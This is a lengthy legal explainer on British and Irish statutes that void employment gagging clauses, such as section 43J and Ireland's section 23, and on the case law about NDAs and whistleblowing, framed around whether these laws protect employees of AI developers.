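# Laws That Void Employment Gagging Clauses in the United Kingdom, Ireland and Canada, and Whether They Protect AI Developers' Employees

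## What gagging clauses do and what it means to void them

A gagging clause is any contract term that stops a worker from disclosing information or criticising an employer, whatever the contract calls it. Employers have ordinary reasons for such terms, such as keeping client lists and unreleased products secret. The same terms can also hide sexual harassment, fraud or a dangerous product. Since 1998, legislators in the United Kingdom, Ireland and Canada have passed statutes that make some gagging clauses void, which means that the clause has no legal effect and a worker does not breach the contract by ignoring it. The statutes differ in which wrongs they cover, who may speak and to whom. Those differences determine how much they would help an AI developer's employee who believed that a system, or the way the company tests or releases it, could cause serious harm.

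### Clauses at hiring, at work and on leaving

The first such term is usually in the worker's employment contract. One example, quoted in *Linklaters LLP v Mellish* (Warby, 2019), bound the director of business development and marketing at Linklaters, a multinational law firm. It forbade him to disclose confidential information about clients, the firm, its partners or its employees, and it defined that information "without limitation", with client lists, marketing plans and financial figures as examples. The duty continued after he left, for as long as the information stayed confidential. The only exceptions were for disclosures required by a law, a regulator's rule or a court order, and for information that became public through no fault of his. The quoted wording does not treat a harassment complaint differently from a client list.

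Staff handbooks and the rules of bonus and share plans add further terms during employment. A worker who leaves may sign a settlement agreement, a contract that gives up legal claims, usually for money and often with a promise of confidentiality. It may include both a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which keeps specified information secret, and a non-disparagement clause, which is a promise not to criticise the other party. The non-disparagement clause can restrict more speech, because it can forbid true criticism based entirely on public facts. *Make Work Pay* (2026), a UK Government consultation paper on new limits to such terms, calls them all "NDAs", as does much public debate.

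Some contracts also penalise workers financially for speaking, by making them repay a settlement or lose shares they would otherwise have received. OpenAI's exit agreements made the threat of losing shares widely known in 2024.

### How an employer enforces them

The fastest remedy is an injunction, a court order not to speak. On 23 January 2019 Frank Mellish, the former Linklaters director, emailed the firm's leaders that he would shortly give interviews about its culture and its "ongoing struggle" with women in the workplace. Eight days later, with Mellish absent and unrepresented, Warby ordered him not to disclose eleven categories of information and to name any journalist he had already told. Linklaters did not try to stop him from describing his general impressions, but he could no longer give details of the three incidents he meant to support them with. Such an injunction can bind a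 former employee worldwide, and an outsider who knows of it and defeats its purpose will often be in contempt of court too.

An employer can also sue for damages. In *Gap Group North East Limited v Paul Palmer*, the defendant quarrelled with a waste company over the value of his shares, then emailed confidential business information and allegations of bribery to twelve people, including competitors (Spencer, 2023). The company sued for damages and an injunction. He admitted full liability a week into the trial, after giving evidence.

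Damages depend on proof of loss, though, and the loss is often hard to show. *High Court rules employer had to pay settlement* (Gullick, 2020) describes a maker of dog kennels that had agreed to pay a former employee £15,000 in weekly instalments. The company stopped paying after he told another ex-employee about the settlement and its amount. Two courts held that it had to keep paying, because nothing in the agreement made confidentiality a condition of payment and the breach was not serious enough to end the contract. Mr Justice Cavanagh, who heard the appeal, remarked that the loss from such a breach is often impossible to quantify, which can leave the clause unenforceable in practice. He suggested that the parties state the consequence of a breach in the agreement, such as repayment of some or all of the money. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, settlement payments already often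 depend on compliance with every term.

In Canada, the columnist Jan Wong settled a dispute with *The Globe and Mail* over her dismissal for $209,912. The agreement combined confidentiality and non-disparagement terms with stated consequences for a breach, according to lawyersforemployers.ca's *Loose Lips Sink Ships*. Wong later published a memoir. The newspaper complained of 23 phrases in it, and the arbitrator found that at least four broke the agreement by revealing that the paper had paid her. Wong had believed she could discuss the settlement as long as she didn't disclose the exact sum. The arbitrator ordered her to repay the full settlement, as LawNow's *I can’t disclose the amount of money I received* recounts, and an Ontario court upheld the order in 2014, according to Hicks Morley's *Divisional Court Upholds Jan Wong’s Obligation to Repay Settlement Funds* (2014).

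With forfeiture, the employer does not even have to ask for money back. In *Imam-Sadeque v BlueBay Asset Management (Services) Ltd* (Popplewell, 2012), a fund manager held about £1.7 million of fund units that had not yet vested, so they were not yet finally his. Under the bonus plan, he would lose them if he resigned. In a leaving agreement, his employer promised to treat him as a "Good Leaver", who keeps the units, if he complied with that agreement and his employment contract. He broke both by helping a competitor to set up and to recruit a colleague, so he lost the units.

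He argued that this was a penalty. English courts will not enforce a term that punishes a breach of contract without commercial justification. Popplewell held that this rule did not help him, for two reasons. First, the agreement had offered an extra benefit on a condition he never met, so he never gained it, and the units lapsed under the older rules of the bonus plan. Second, even if the breach had cost him the units, they were only contingent rights, unlike wages already earned, which the rule can protect. The case did not concern whistleblowing, and the Supreme Court restated the penalty rule in 2015, so the result does not automatically apply to whistleblowers. The reasoning is still worrying for anyone paid largely in unvested shares, because the employer can withhold the shares without proving a loss or starting a case, and the worker then has to sue.

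### The public-interest defence

Long before any statute, English judges declined to protect some secrets. In *Gartside v Outram* (1856), a business asked the court to stop a former sales clerk from disclosing its dealings, and the clerk replied that the business had defrauded its customers. Vice-Chancellor Wood reasoned that if an employer tells an employee that he will falsify the sales notes and orders him to keep quiet, the employee may leave and tell the customers. He said there was "no confidence as to the disclosure of iniquity". Lawyers have called this principle the iniquity rule ever since.

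Later judges widened the principle. In *Initial Services Ltd v Putterill* (1967), a sales manager resigned, took documents to a newspaper and said that the company had failed to register agreements as competition law required. Lord Denning held that the principle extended beyond crime and fraud to any misconduct that ought to be disclosed in the public interest. In *Fraser v Evans* (1969), he called iniquity "merely an instance of just cause or excuse for breaking confidence".

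*Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans* (1985) is the closest of these cases to a safety concern. Two former employees gave the press internal documents about faults in the Lion Intoximeter, the device police used to measure drivers' blood alcohol. The company obtained an injunction but lost it on appeal. The appeal judges accepted that the documents were confidential and that the two had taken them unlawfully, but held that the defence did not require serious wrongdoing by the company. It was enough that convictions might rest on an unreliable instrument.

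The modern test comes from cases against newspapers. *ABC & Others v Telegraph Media Group Limited* (Etherton, Underhill and Henderson, 2018) reviews them. A court asks whether, in all the circumstances, it is in the public interest to break the duty of confidence. It is not enough that the public would be interested, or even that the subject matters to the public. The judges accepted that the public interest can include debate about conduct that breaks no existing rule but perhaps should be prohibited, which helps a worker who fears harm but cannot point to an offence. However, an express promise arguably weighs more heavily against disclosure than a duty that arises from the relationship alone, and a promise in a freely negotiated settlement, made with independent legal advice, weighs more heavily still.

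In that case, five employees had accused a senior executive of discreditable conduct and settled for substantial sums, with NDAs that left them free to report crimes. When *The Daily Telegraph* prepared a story, a High Court judge refused an injunction because he found that publication would serve the public interest. The Court of Appeal reversed him and barred the paper from publishing until trial. It faulted him for ignoring the legitimate uses of NDAs and noted that two of the five complainants supported the injunction. Lord Hain, a member of the House of Lords, then named the executive, Sir Philip Green, under parliamentary privilege, according to Fieldfisher's *ABC & Ors v Telegraph Media Group [2018] EWCA Civ 2329*. The case never went to trial, and in February 2019 the court allowed the claimants to drop their request for an injunction, according to a case note on *Arcadia Group Ltd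 and Others v Telegraph Media Group Ltd* (2019).

The defence was not tested at trial in *Linklaters LLP & Anor v Mellish* (2019) either. The judge, Warby, accepted that the public has a legitimate interest in how large firms treat their staff, but held that a general wish to talk about "culture" did not justify revealing sensitive details about other people, at least two of whom had said they did not want publicity. Evidence of persistent and serious wrongdoing might have changed the balance. Warby explained that the parties had settled within four weeks of the email to the firm's leaders, and that Mellish had signed undertakings to keep silent and destroy documents.

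So the defence is real, but workers cannot know beforehand whether it will protect them. The law provides no list of protected subjects and no procedure for securing the defence in advance. A judge applies it to the facts of each case, either at a hurried hearing before publication, where the employer must normally show only that it will probably win at trial, or after the worker has spoken and is defending a claim. In *Lion Laboratories* and in the *Telegraph* case, judges at different levels disagreed about the same material. A worker with a mortgage and unvested shares may reasonably stay silent rather than risk losing. Ireland and the Canadian provinces outside Quebec inherited this body of law from England, though their courts may develop it in their own way.

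### Four tools, and the gaps between them

A statute can replace some of that guesswork with a rule, and legislators have four main ways of doing so.

- **Voiding the clause.** Section 202A of the Employment Rights Act 1996, which ministers had not yet brought into force in April 2026, will void a term in so far as it prevents a worker from speaking about certain harassment or discrimination.
- **Forbidding the employer to use it.** Since August 2025 universities and other higher education providers in England may not enter into NDAs with staff or students about complaints of sexual misconduct, harassment or bullying.
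- **Punishing its use.** In 2018 a committee of British MPs asked the government to make the misuse of confidentiality clauses an offence, a proposal that Etherton and colleagues quoted.
- **Protecting the worker from retaliation.** Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 lets a worker claim compensation from an employer who dismisses them for a qualifying report of wrongdoing.

In the first of these, the words "in so far as" mean that only the offending part of a clause is void. A term like the one Mellish signed would therefore still protect client lists but would no longer restrict speech about harassment.

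Voiding a gagging clause stops the employer from enforcing the worker's promise. It does not by itself stop the employer from dismissing the worker or refusing a reference. It also does not clearly remove the duty of confidence that courts infer from the circumstances, without any contract. If the employer relied on that duty, the worker would again need the public-interest defence, but without the extra weight of an express promise against them. Forfeiture is a harder problem because, if a plan merely makes shares conditional on silence, a court has to decide whether the condition "prevents" the worker from speaking. On reasoning like Popplewell's, an employer could argue that the worker was always free to speak and only failed to earn a benefit.

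Measures other than voiding a clause also leave gaps. A fine punishes the employer but may not help a worker who has already signed. A ban on offering a clause does not by itself determine how a court should treat one that an employer obtained anyway.

Workers who are protected from retaliation can also be ordered to keep quiet. Jerry Logo, who called himself a whistleblower, used documents he had taken from his employer, Payone, in employment tribunal proceedings against it. The judgment, which Littleton Chambers quotes, describes the copying as unlawful. Another judge had already struck out his defence to Payone's separate High Court claim, and in 2024 the court permanently barred him from using the material again, even though he had used it in open tribunal hearings (11KBW, 2024). Isaacs's *High Court hands down judgment in the case of Sinclair Pharmaceuticals Limited* describes a dispute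 in which the High Court instead lifted an interim injunction and left the question of iniquity to the tribunal.

### Two families of law, in three countries

Three questions sort the statutes: what may the worker speak about, who counts as a protected speaker, and who may listen?

Whistleblowing laws cover a broad list of wrongdoing, including crime and danger to health and safety, and protect workers whether or not the wrongdoing affected them personally. A report to the employer or to a regulator named in the law qualifies for protection fairly easily, while a report to a journalist has to meet much harder conditions. Misconduct laws cover only harassment, discrimination or crime, and the people who speak under them are typically victims, witnesses or colleagues. These laws often let the speaker tell anyone, although some allow disclosure only to the police, regulators and support services,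 and some allow an NDA that the worker wanted. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe will rarely have a concern that misconduct laws cover, and may find that whistleblowing laws don't protect a report to the recipient they had in mind.

Coverage also depends on geography. The United Kingdom has three legal jurisdictions: England and Wales, Scotland, and Northern Ireland. The UK Parliament makes employment law for the first two, which form Great Britain, but Northern Ireland makes its own, so the regulations under section 202A will not extend there. The UK Government lists other restrictions that cover a still smaller area, such as the ban on university NDAs, which applies only in England. Ireland is a single jurisdiction and has a statute of each kind. In Canada the matter falls mostly to the provinces, and in February 2026 Prince Edward Island was the only Canadian jurisdiction with a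 standalone law on NDAs, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Misuse of non-disclosure agreements*. British Columbia was then still considering whether to legislate, and its officials noted that some existing NDAs may already be unenforceable.

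## Great Britain from 1998: clauses that block protected disclosures

Britain's whistleblowing law followed a series of disasters and scandals at organisations where people were afraid to speak up. Protect, a charity that advises whistleblowers, lists four in its open letter *UK whistleblowing law is stuck in 1998* (2025). They are the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987, the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the Clapham rail crash in 1988, and the collapse of the bank BCCI in 1991. Protect says staff feared raising safety concerns in the first three cases.

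Parliament passed the Public Interest Disclosure Act in 1998, and its main provisions took effect in July 1999. It added a new part to the Employment Rights Act 1996, the main statute on individual employment rights in England, Wales and Scotland. According to *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, the Act's original aims were to give workers a route for reporting wrongdoing, to protect and compensate those who use it, and to change workplace culture so that employers act on what they hear. The National Law Review observed in *A Good Start* (2025) that the Act did not aim to make sure somebody resolves the worker's concern.

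The new part defines which reports qualify for protection. Under other sections of the 1996 Act, a worker who is dismissed or suffers a lesser "detriment", such as a bad reference, because of such a report can claim compensation in an employment tribunal. Parliament added section 43J because that right would do little to protect workers if employers could write a promise of silence into the contract.

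### Section 43J, phrase by phrase

Under section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a term in an agreement between a worker and "his employer" is "void in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing that meets legal tests for its subject, the worker's belief and who receives it. Ireland later put a similar rule in section 23 of its whistleblowing Act.

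The words "void in so far as" in effect give the clause an unwritten exception for protected disclosures. The exception depends on who receives the information as well as on its content, so the same clause can be void when a nurse writes to the health regulator about falsified records but binding when she sends the same letter to a newspaper. She does not have to ask a court to set the clause aside before she speaks, but no court or official will confirm in advance that the exception applies to her.

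"Purports" refers to what the clause says, so it should not matter that the employer has never tried to enforce it. "Preclude" is harder to interpret. It plainly covers a flat ban, and a non-disparagement clause is as much a "provision" as an NDA is. A term that makes a worker repay a settlement after breaking confidentiality is probably also unenforceable against a worker who makes a protected disclosure. If the promise of silence is void as regards that disclosure, the worker has not breached it and the repayment term is not triggered.

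A term that makes shares lapse unless the holder stays silent is less clearly void, because Popplewell treated a similar loss in the BlueBay case as a benefit never earned. The worker could reply that section 203 of the Act, *Restrictions on contracting out*, voids terms that "exclude or limit" any of the Act's provisions, and that "limit" is wider than "preclude". The worker could also claim compensation, since withholding shares because of a protected disclosure looks like a detriment. The worker would have to sue to make either argument.

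The agreement must be with "his employer", though it need not be the employment contract. Settlement agreements count, including promises to drop a tribunal claim, but NDAs with clients or investors do not. A share plan made only with an overseas parent company may not count, which could matter to the British staff of foreign AI developers. Section 43K extends the usual definition of "worker" to include agency staff, some contractors, various NHS practitioners and certain trainees. For an agency worker, the "employer" is whoever in practice sets most of the terms. People who are genuinely in business for themselves usually remain outside the definition.

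Section 43J voids only provisions in agreements. Judges can also infer a duty of confidence without a contract, and a worker who made a protected disclosure would still need the public-interest defence against a claim for breach of that duty. The worker would probably have a strong case, because Parliament has chosen to protect that kind of disclosure.

### Information, belief and the listed kinds of wrongdoing

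Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act sets out the test for a protected disclosure. Suppose an engineer at a lift manufacturer has test results suggesting that a brake slips in cold weather.

She must first disclose *information*, meaning facts such as the results themselves. "This company doesn't care about safety" would probably not count as information on its own, but she may make an allegation alongside the facts.

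She must also reasonably believe that the information tends to show wrongdoing of a listed kind and that disclosing it is in the public interest. She can qualify even if she is wrong about the brake. The public-interest requirement dates from June 2013. Ministers wanted it to stop workers from using the Act to complain about breaches of their own contracts. The same reform removed the requirement of good faith, so an engineer with a grudge against her manager can qualify, though a tribunal may reduce her compensation.

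The wrongdoing must fall within a closed list:

- a criminal offence
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to any individual's health or safety
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of these
- sexual harassment, since 6 April 2026.

The wrong may be past, present or likely in the future. The health-and-safety item suits the engineer best because she does not have to identify a law the company has broken. Workers with concerns unrelated to health or the environment generally have to point to a crime or a breached legal obligation, because the list does not include practices that are merely reckless or unethical.

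The law firm CMS, in *Discrimination and harassment changes*, doubts that adding sexual harassment to the wrongdoing that workers can report with protection lowered the threshold much. Workers could already present it as a crime or a breach of equality law, and they must still meet the public-interest test. CMS thinks they are more likely to pass it when they expose a wider failure, such as an ineffective complaints process, than when they describe only their own mistreatment. It still expects more harassment complaints under whistleblowing policies and perhaps more applications for interim relief, a temporary order that a dismissed whistleblower can seek before the full hearing but that is not available in an ordinary harassment claim.

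Under section 43B(2), it does not matter where the wrongdoing happens or which country's law applies to it. A worker in Leeds can therefore report that a subsidiary in Brazil is breaking Brazilian law. A worker based abroad must also show that British employment law covers them.

Under section 43B(3), a disclosure does not qualify for protection if the worker commits an offence by making it, as an official may do by passing defence secrets to a journalist. Section 43J then does not void the gagging clause. Section 43B(3) applies only if the disclosure itself is an offence, so it does not cover how the worker obtained the documents. An employer may pursue that separately, as Payone did against Jerry Logo. A further exclusion removes protection when lawyers, or others who receive information in the course of legal advice, reveal legally privileged information.

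### Whom the worker may tell

A report that meets these tests is a "qualifying" disclosure. It becomes protected only if the worker makes it to a recipient the Act allows, and most of the conditions are stricter for recipients further removed from the employer.

| Recipient | Section | What the worker needs besides a qualifying disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Employer, or another person responsible for the problem | 43C | Nothing more for the employer; for another person, a reasonable belief that the problem is mainly theirs |
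| Legal adviser | 43D | To be seeking legal advice |
| Government minister | 43E | An employer that ministers appoint under statute, or a body with such appointees among its members |
| Prescribed person | 43F | Reasonable belief that the subject is within that body's remit and that the information is substantially true |
| Anyone else, including the press | 43G | Reasonable belief in substantial truth, no motive of personal gain, one of three preconditions, and a reasonable decision overall |
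| Anyone else, if the failure is exceptionally serious | 43H | The same as for 43G, without the three preconditions |

A report through a channel the employer has authorised, such as an outside hotline, counts as a report to the employer. The ministerial route is meant for staff of certain public bodies, so the lift engineer could not use it.

Prescribed persons are mostly regulators. An order made in 2014 lists them, and many can investigate and take enforcement action, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector*. The engineer could go to the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator for workplace safety. She would need to reasonably believe that her information was substantially true, whereas a report inside the company needs only information that tends to show a danger.

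A newspaper is much harder. She cannot sell the story, because she must not act for personal gain. She must also meet one of the three preconditions:

- She has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.
- She reasonably believes that her employer will retaliate if she tells either of them.
- No prescribed person covers the problem, and she reasonably believes that telling her employer would probably lead to the concealment or destruction of evidence.

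Even then, going to the newspaper must be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the problem is and whether it is continuing. If she had already reported the problem, the tribunal also considers what the employer or regulator did about it and whether she followed the employer's own procedure. The tribunal must also consider any duty of confidentiality that the employer owes to someone else, such as a customer.

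The Act does not define "exceptionally serious". A worker who relies on section 43H risks a tribunal later disagreeing about how serious the problem was or whether the worker chose the right recipient.

The Employment Rights (Northern Ireland) Order 1996 contains parallel rules, including one on gagging clauses that matches section 43J. Changes to the British Act do not automatically apply in Northern Ireland, so a worker there has to check the Order and Northern Ireland's own list of prescribed persons.

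### Selling the claim while keeping the right to speak

A worker who has blown the whistle is free to repeat the report and may also have a legal claim for retaliation. Section 43J voids any agreement to give up that freedom, even if the employer pays for it, but the employer can pay the worker to settle the claim, subject to section 203.

Under section 203, a promise not to bring tribunal proceedings under the Act is generally void. There are two main exceptions. One is a settlement agreement, which must be in writing, relate to "the particular proceedings" and name an insured, independent adviser who has explained its terms and effect to the worker. The other is an agreement reached through Acas, the public conciliation service. Lawyers call this kind of agreement a COT3.

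In *Hinton v University of East London* (2005), the Court of Appeal read the conditions for settlement agreements strictly. David Hinton, a principal lecturer, said that the university had mistreated him for reporting financial and procedural irregularities. In July 2003 he agreed to take early retirement and settle "all claims in all jurisdictions". The agreement listed eleven kinds of claim but not whistleblowing, although his advisers had raised it in earlier correspondence. The judges held that the general words covered his claim under contract law but did not satisfy section 203 because they did not relate to particular proceedings. Lord Justice Mummery wrote that employment protection would be worthless if a general waiver could remove it "at the stroke of a pen". Lady Justice Smith added that an agreement must identify each claim by a description such as "unfair dismissal" or by its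 section number, and that naming the whole 1996 Act would not be enough.

An employer can satisfy *Hinton* by adding a line to the list, though the worker and the adviser can then at least see what the worker is giving up. A COT3 does not need that line, as the Employment Appeal Tribunal confirmed in *Dr Sara Ajaz v Homerton University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2023). Ajaz, a hospital doctor, had settled a claim based on nine alleged protected disclosures and stayed in her job. She later alleged that three consultants had refused to help with her retraining because of the same nine disclosures.

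She had promised in the COT3 not to reactivate the "issues/complaints" in her first case, and the tribunal held that one of those issues was whether the nine disclosures were protected. She argued that, on this reading, section 43J made the promise void. The tribunal disagreed because no term in the agreement stopped her from repeating the old disclosures or making new ones. She had only given up the right to reopen a settled dispute about the old ones, although this meant that a claim over later retaliation might fail.

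*Darlington v London Borough of Islington* (2026) went further. Mrs Darlington, who taught babies and toddlers at a London school, had raised a safeguarding issue and complained to Ofsted, the schools inspectorate. After she left, a nursery run by the same council offered her a job, then withdrew the offer when the school sent a poor reference. She blamed her disclosures. In September 2021 she settled through Acas, and the school agreed to write a new reference. By then she had applied to the nursery again, and in October it turned her down despite the better reference.

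Her COT3 covered claims she "may have in the future", including claims from "events occurring after this agreement". Her barrister argued that no reasonable person would have meant to let the council victimise her for the rest of her career. Lord Fairley, the president of the Employment Appeal Tribunal, rejected the argument in January 2026. He reasoned that the parties had good reason to settle future claims about the same disclosures, because both knew about the second application and the Court of Appeal had held in *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006) that workers can sue a former employer for later retaliation. He also found their wording clear enough to cover such claims.

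Octon-Burke (2026) concludes in *Darlington v London Borough Of Islington*, a note for the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, that employers can protect themselves with precise drafting. She also writes that a disclosure made after a termination agreement could not make the former employer liable, because the employer could no longer dismiss the worker or cause a detriment. That is hard to reconcile with *Woodward* and with the facts of the *Darlington* case, where the first complaint was about a reference written after the job had ended.

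Lord Fairley did not have to decide what would happen if Mrs Darlington made a new disclosure and the council punished her for it. The council could rely on the words "all and any claims", and she could reply that Lord Fairley had tied the settlement to her allegations about the first school.

After these cases, Mrs Darlington may lawfully repeat her warning to Ofsted, and a clause forbidding it would be void. But the council can keep rejecting her because of the original warning without owing her compensation under the Act. A worker who understands that may stay quiet even without a gagging clause.

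### Evidence on whether the law works

The fullest recent evidence comes from the Grant Thornton study, which the Department for Business and Trade commissioned and published in July 2025. Between September and December 2023 the researchers reviewed 67 publications, held six focus groups and interviewed 35 people: 14 whistleblowers, 8 employers' representatives and 13 representatives of prescribed persons. They also analysed tribunal statistics and prescribed persons' annual reports. They tried to extract data from tribunal judgments with a generative AI model, but discarded the results because they were too inaccurate.

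The number of concerns reaching prescribed persons had risen since 2018, though the figures were patchy. Public administration, health and financial services accounted for 96% of the qualifying reports. Whistleblowers and some of the literature pointed to sectors with no specific prescribed person, including retail, construction, manufacturing and technology. Bodies that work across industries, such as the Health and Safety Executive, fill part of that gap. Where no such body covers the concern, a worker who wants to report it outside the company cannot use the fairly easy route of section 43F and may have to meet the conditions for disclosures to the press.

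Most of the whistleblowers who took part said their employers had victimised them. Some people did not know what the protections were or how to qualify for them. Several were surprised to learn that prescribed persons generally cannot protect them from retaliation.

Grant Thornton drew no overall conclusion about whether the framework was effective. It warned that the evidence was skewed towards bad experiences, because people whose employers quietly fixed a problem are hard to find. The fourteen interviews cannot show how common victimisation is, and they reveal even less about people who obeyed a gagging clause, because all the interviewees had spoken up.

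Estimates of how often whistleblowers win at tribunal also vary. According to the National Law Review, Grant Thornton found that whistleblowers succeeded in 38% of cases, close to the 42% average for other claims, while other literature put the share who won compensation at between 3% and 21%. The Review also noted that the cost and strain of a tribunal case push whistleblowers to settle, often with an NDA that makes it harder to pursue the original concern.

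*UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports* (Hodge, 2026) describes a large increase in whistleblowing claims at tribunals. The experts disagreed about whether the cause was better channels for speaking up, poor corporate governance or AI tools that make complaints quicker to prepare. Because these claims allege retaliation, the increase could mean that workers trust the law more or that employers are punishing more whistleblowers.

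### Why workers obey void clauses

Section 43J only makes a clause void. An employer that demands more silence than the law allows pays no fine, and the rest of the agreement survives. A worker who reads "you must not disclose any information about the company to anyone" cannot tell from the wording that the law makes an exception. If she looks up the exception, she still has to decide whether her report would meet the tests for a protected disclosure. A mistake could cost her the settlement money, so for many people it is safer to obey the clause.

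Lawyers still encounter such terms. In November 2026, employment barrister Georgina Calvert-Lee said she continued to see "over-reaching NDAs" in settlement agreements (So, 2026, *UK government seeks to stem the use of NDAs to silence individuals*). She was responding to the prime minister's announcement that new limits on NDAs about crime and workplace harassment would start in January 2027. She called for legislation to make employers "kick this NDA habit".

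*Information watchdog lifts NDA barriers to review* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Information Commission, the UK's data protection regulator, will not use confidentiality agreements to stop current and former employees from contributing to a review of its workplace culture. This assurance goes further than section 43J, because not everything those employees might say would be a protected disclosure.

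Legal advice only partly answers the criticism. The independent adviser on a settlement agreement has to explain its terms and effect, which should include the limits of any gagging clause. But nobody has to advise a new recruit who signs an employment contract, and CMS points out that COT3s do not ordinarily require independent legal advice.

Many agreements do state the exception openly. Ajaz's COT3 stated that nothing in it affected her rights under the Public Interest Disclosure Act or her professional duty to report concerns about patient safety. The mention of patient safety is useful to a doctor, but the mention of the Act helps only readers who know what a protected disclosure is, and Grant Thornton's findings suggest that many do not.

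The threat of professional discipline partly deters solicitors from drafting these clauses. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees solicitors in England and Wales, issued a warning notice on NDAs in November 2020 and has since issued others. A solicitor who drafts a term barring protected disclosures may breach that guidance, according to Octon-Burke, though she reads the notices as leaving employers free to settle future retaliation claims. In November 2026 the regulator's chief executive, Sarah Rapson, said that a solicitor's duty to a client does not excuse "silencing people who have a legitimate issue to raise", and promised action against misconduct. The risk of discipline falls on the solicitor, not on a personnel manager who copies an old template, and a different body regulates Scottish solicitors.

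Parliament could penalise employers for clauses that block protected disclosures, but the offence would be hard to define. Almost any broad confidentiality clause is void to some extent, because its wording would cover some protected disclosure. A law that punished everyone who wrote one would catch most employers, including those with no wrongdoing to hide. A narrower rule could require every confidentiality clause to state in plain language whom the worker may still tell, and penalise employers who leave this out.

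### Proposals for reform in 2026

Grant Thornton collected many suggestions for reform without endorsing them. Those in its *Appendices A to K* include a wider definition of "worker", the removal of the public-interest test, more prescribed persons for particular sectors, and offences for organisations that lack reasonable procedures for receiving and answering concerns. In November 2025 a bill before the House of Commons proposed an independent Office of the Whistleblower, according to the National Law Review. Protect also wants reform and says the law has "repeatedly failed those it was meant to protect".

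In February 2026 Kate Dearden, a business minister, conceded in a written answer to Parliament, *Disclosure of Information* (2026), that the framework "may not be operating as effectively as it should". In April she said that the government would consult in the summer. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade opened the consultation, *Whistleblowing* (2026), on 12 October, and it closes on 8 January 2027. It seeks views on how the framework in the 1996 Act is working and on options for changing it.

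It also proposes that the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, should pay people who report economic crime. Ward-Brennan (2026) reported in *'Moral hazard'* that some lawyers warn such rewards could backfire. The scheme would not pay an engineer who reported a faulty brake unless the company's conduct was also an economic crime.

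## Ireland from 2014 to 2024: a whistleblowing law and a harassment law

Ireland passed its general whistleblowing law, the Protected Disclosures Act 2014, sixteen years after Britain passed its own. The Act took effect on 15 July 2014 and follows much of the British design, including a list of wrongdoing, a test of reasonable belief and stricter conditions for telling outsiders. It voids more gagging clauses than the British law does, and it also bars most lawsuits over a protected disclosure. Amendments in force since January 2023 brought it into line with an EU directive. In 2024 the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, added a law that bans most NDAs about harassment and discrimination at work.

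### Section 23 and the agreements it covers

Section 23 of the 2014 Act begins "Any provision in an agreement is void in so far as it purports" and then lists four things that a provision may not do. In the Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014), an official consolidated text, they are:

- "to prohibit or restrict the making of protected disclosures"
- to exclude or limit any provision of the Act
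- to stop a person from bringing proceedings under the Act
- to stop a person from suing for breach of contract over anything done in consequence of a protected disclosure.

Ireland's section 23 also covers agreements with parties other than the employer, such as an NDA that a consultant signs with her employer's client, or a share plan that a foreign parent company runs for the staff of its Irish subsidiary. Britain's section 43J applies only to agreements between a worker and "his employer".

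"Restrict" is also wider than "preclude", the British verb. Suppose a contract allows a worker to contact a regulator only after a manager has approved the wording or the legal department has had ten days' notice. A British employer could argue that this term does not preclude disclosure, but an Irish employer would struggle to argue that it does not restrict it.

A term that makes shares lapse if the holder reports wrongdoing is also easier to attack, though the employer could still use Popplewell's reasoning from the BlueBay case and describe the shares as a benefit the worker never earned. The worker could answer that the Act forbids employers to penalise people for protected disclosures, that it defines penalisation to include financial penalties and loss of income, and that a plan authorising the forfeiture would "limit" that protection. If the plan also barred the worker from suing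 for the shares, the last item on the list would void that part.

In Britain, section 203 lets a worker who has taken independent advice give up a retaliation claim for money. Section 23's rule on proceedings has no such exception, so taken literally it would let an Irish worker accept payment for dropping a claim and then bring the claim anyway. A court might avoid that result by treating the settlement of an existing dispute differently from an advance waiver of rights, but the section does not make that distinction. A clause like Mrs Darlington's, which waived claims over future events, would probably be much harder to defend in Ireland.

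Since 2023 the Act has also implemented the EU Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). The directive sets minimum protection for people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas. Member states had until 17 December 2021 to comply, and Ireland's amending Act of 2022 took effect about a year late.

Article 24 of the directive requires each state to ensure that nobody can waive or limit the directive's rights through an "agreement, policy, form or condition of employment", including a promise to take future disputes to private arbitration. The list of amendments in the Irish Statute Book's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014), which runs to May 2026, shows no change to section 23, so Irish legislators apparently thought it already met this requirement. The two provisions don't match exactly, because a staff policy that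 an employer issues on its own authority may not be an "agreement" under section 23. Directives bind governments rather than private employers, but Irish courts must interpret domestic law consistently with them where they can, so a judge might well read "agreement" broadly.

### Relevant wrongdoing

As in Britain, the law protects a worker only if she reasonably believes that the information she discloses tends to show a listed kind of wrongdoing. The list in the Law Reform Commission's text includes the main British items, such as crimes, breaches of legal obligations, danger to health or safety, and concealment. It adds misuse of public money, and gross mismanagement or oppressive conduct by public bodies.

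The 2022 amendments added breaches of EU law on subjects such as product safety, consumer protection, personal data and the security of computer networks. A worker can also report conduct that "defeats the object or purpose" of those EU rules, even if the conduct complies with their wording. Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the directive to reports about breaches of that Act.

The worker does not have to show that her disclosure is in the public interest. Her motive does not affect whether the Act protects the disclosure, though a court or tribunal may reduce her compensation by up to a quarter if getting the wrongdoing investigated was not her main reason for speaking. In legal proceedings, a disclosure counts as protected until someone proves otherwise. An employer that wants to enforce a confidentiality clause therefore has to prove that the Act does not cover the disclosure, whereas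 in Britain the burden of proof is generally on the worker.

Regulations of June 2018 made motive matter when workers disclosed trade secrets, by requiring them to have acted to protect the general public interest. The 2022 Act repealed that rule, so a report that includes source code or test results must now meet the same tests as any other.

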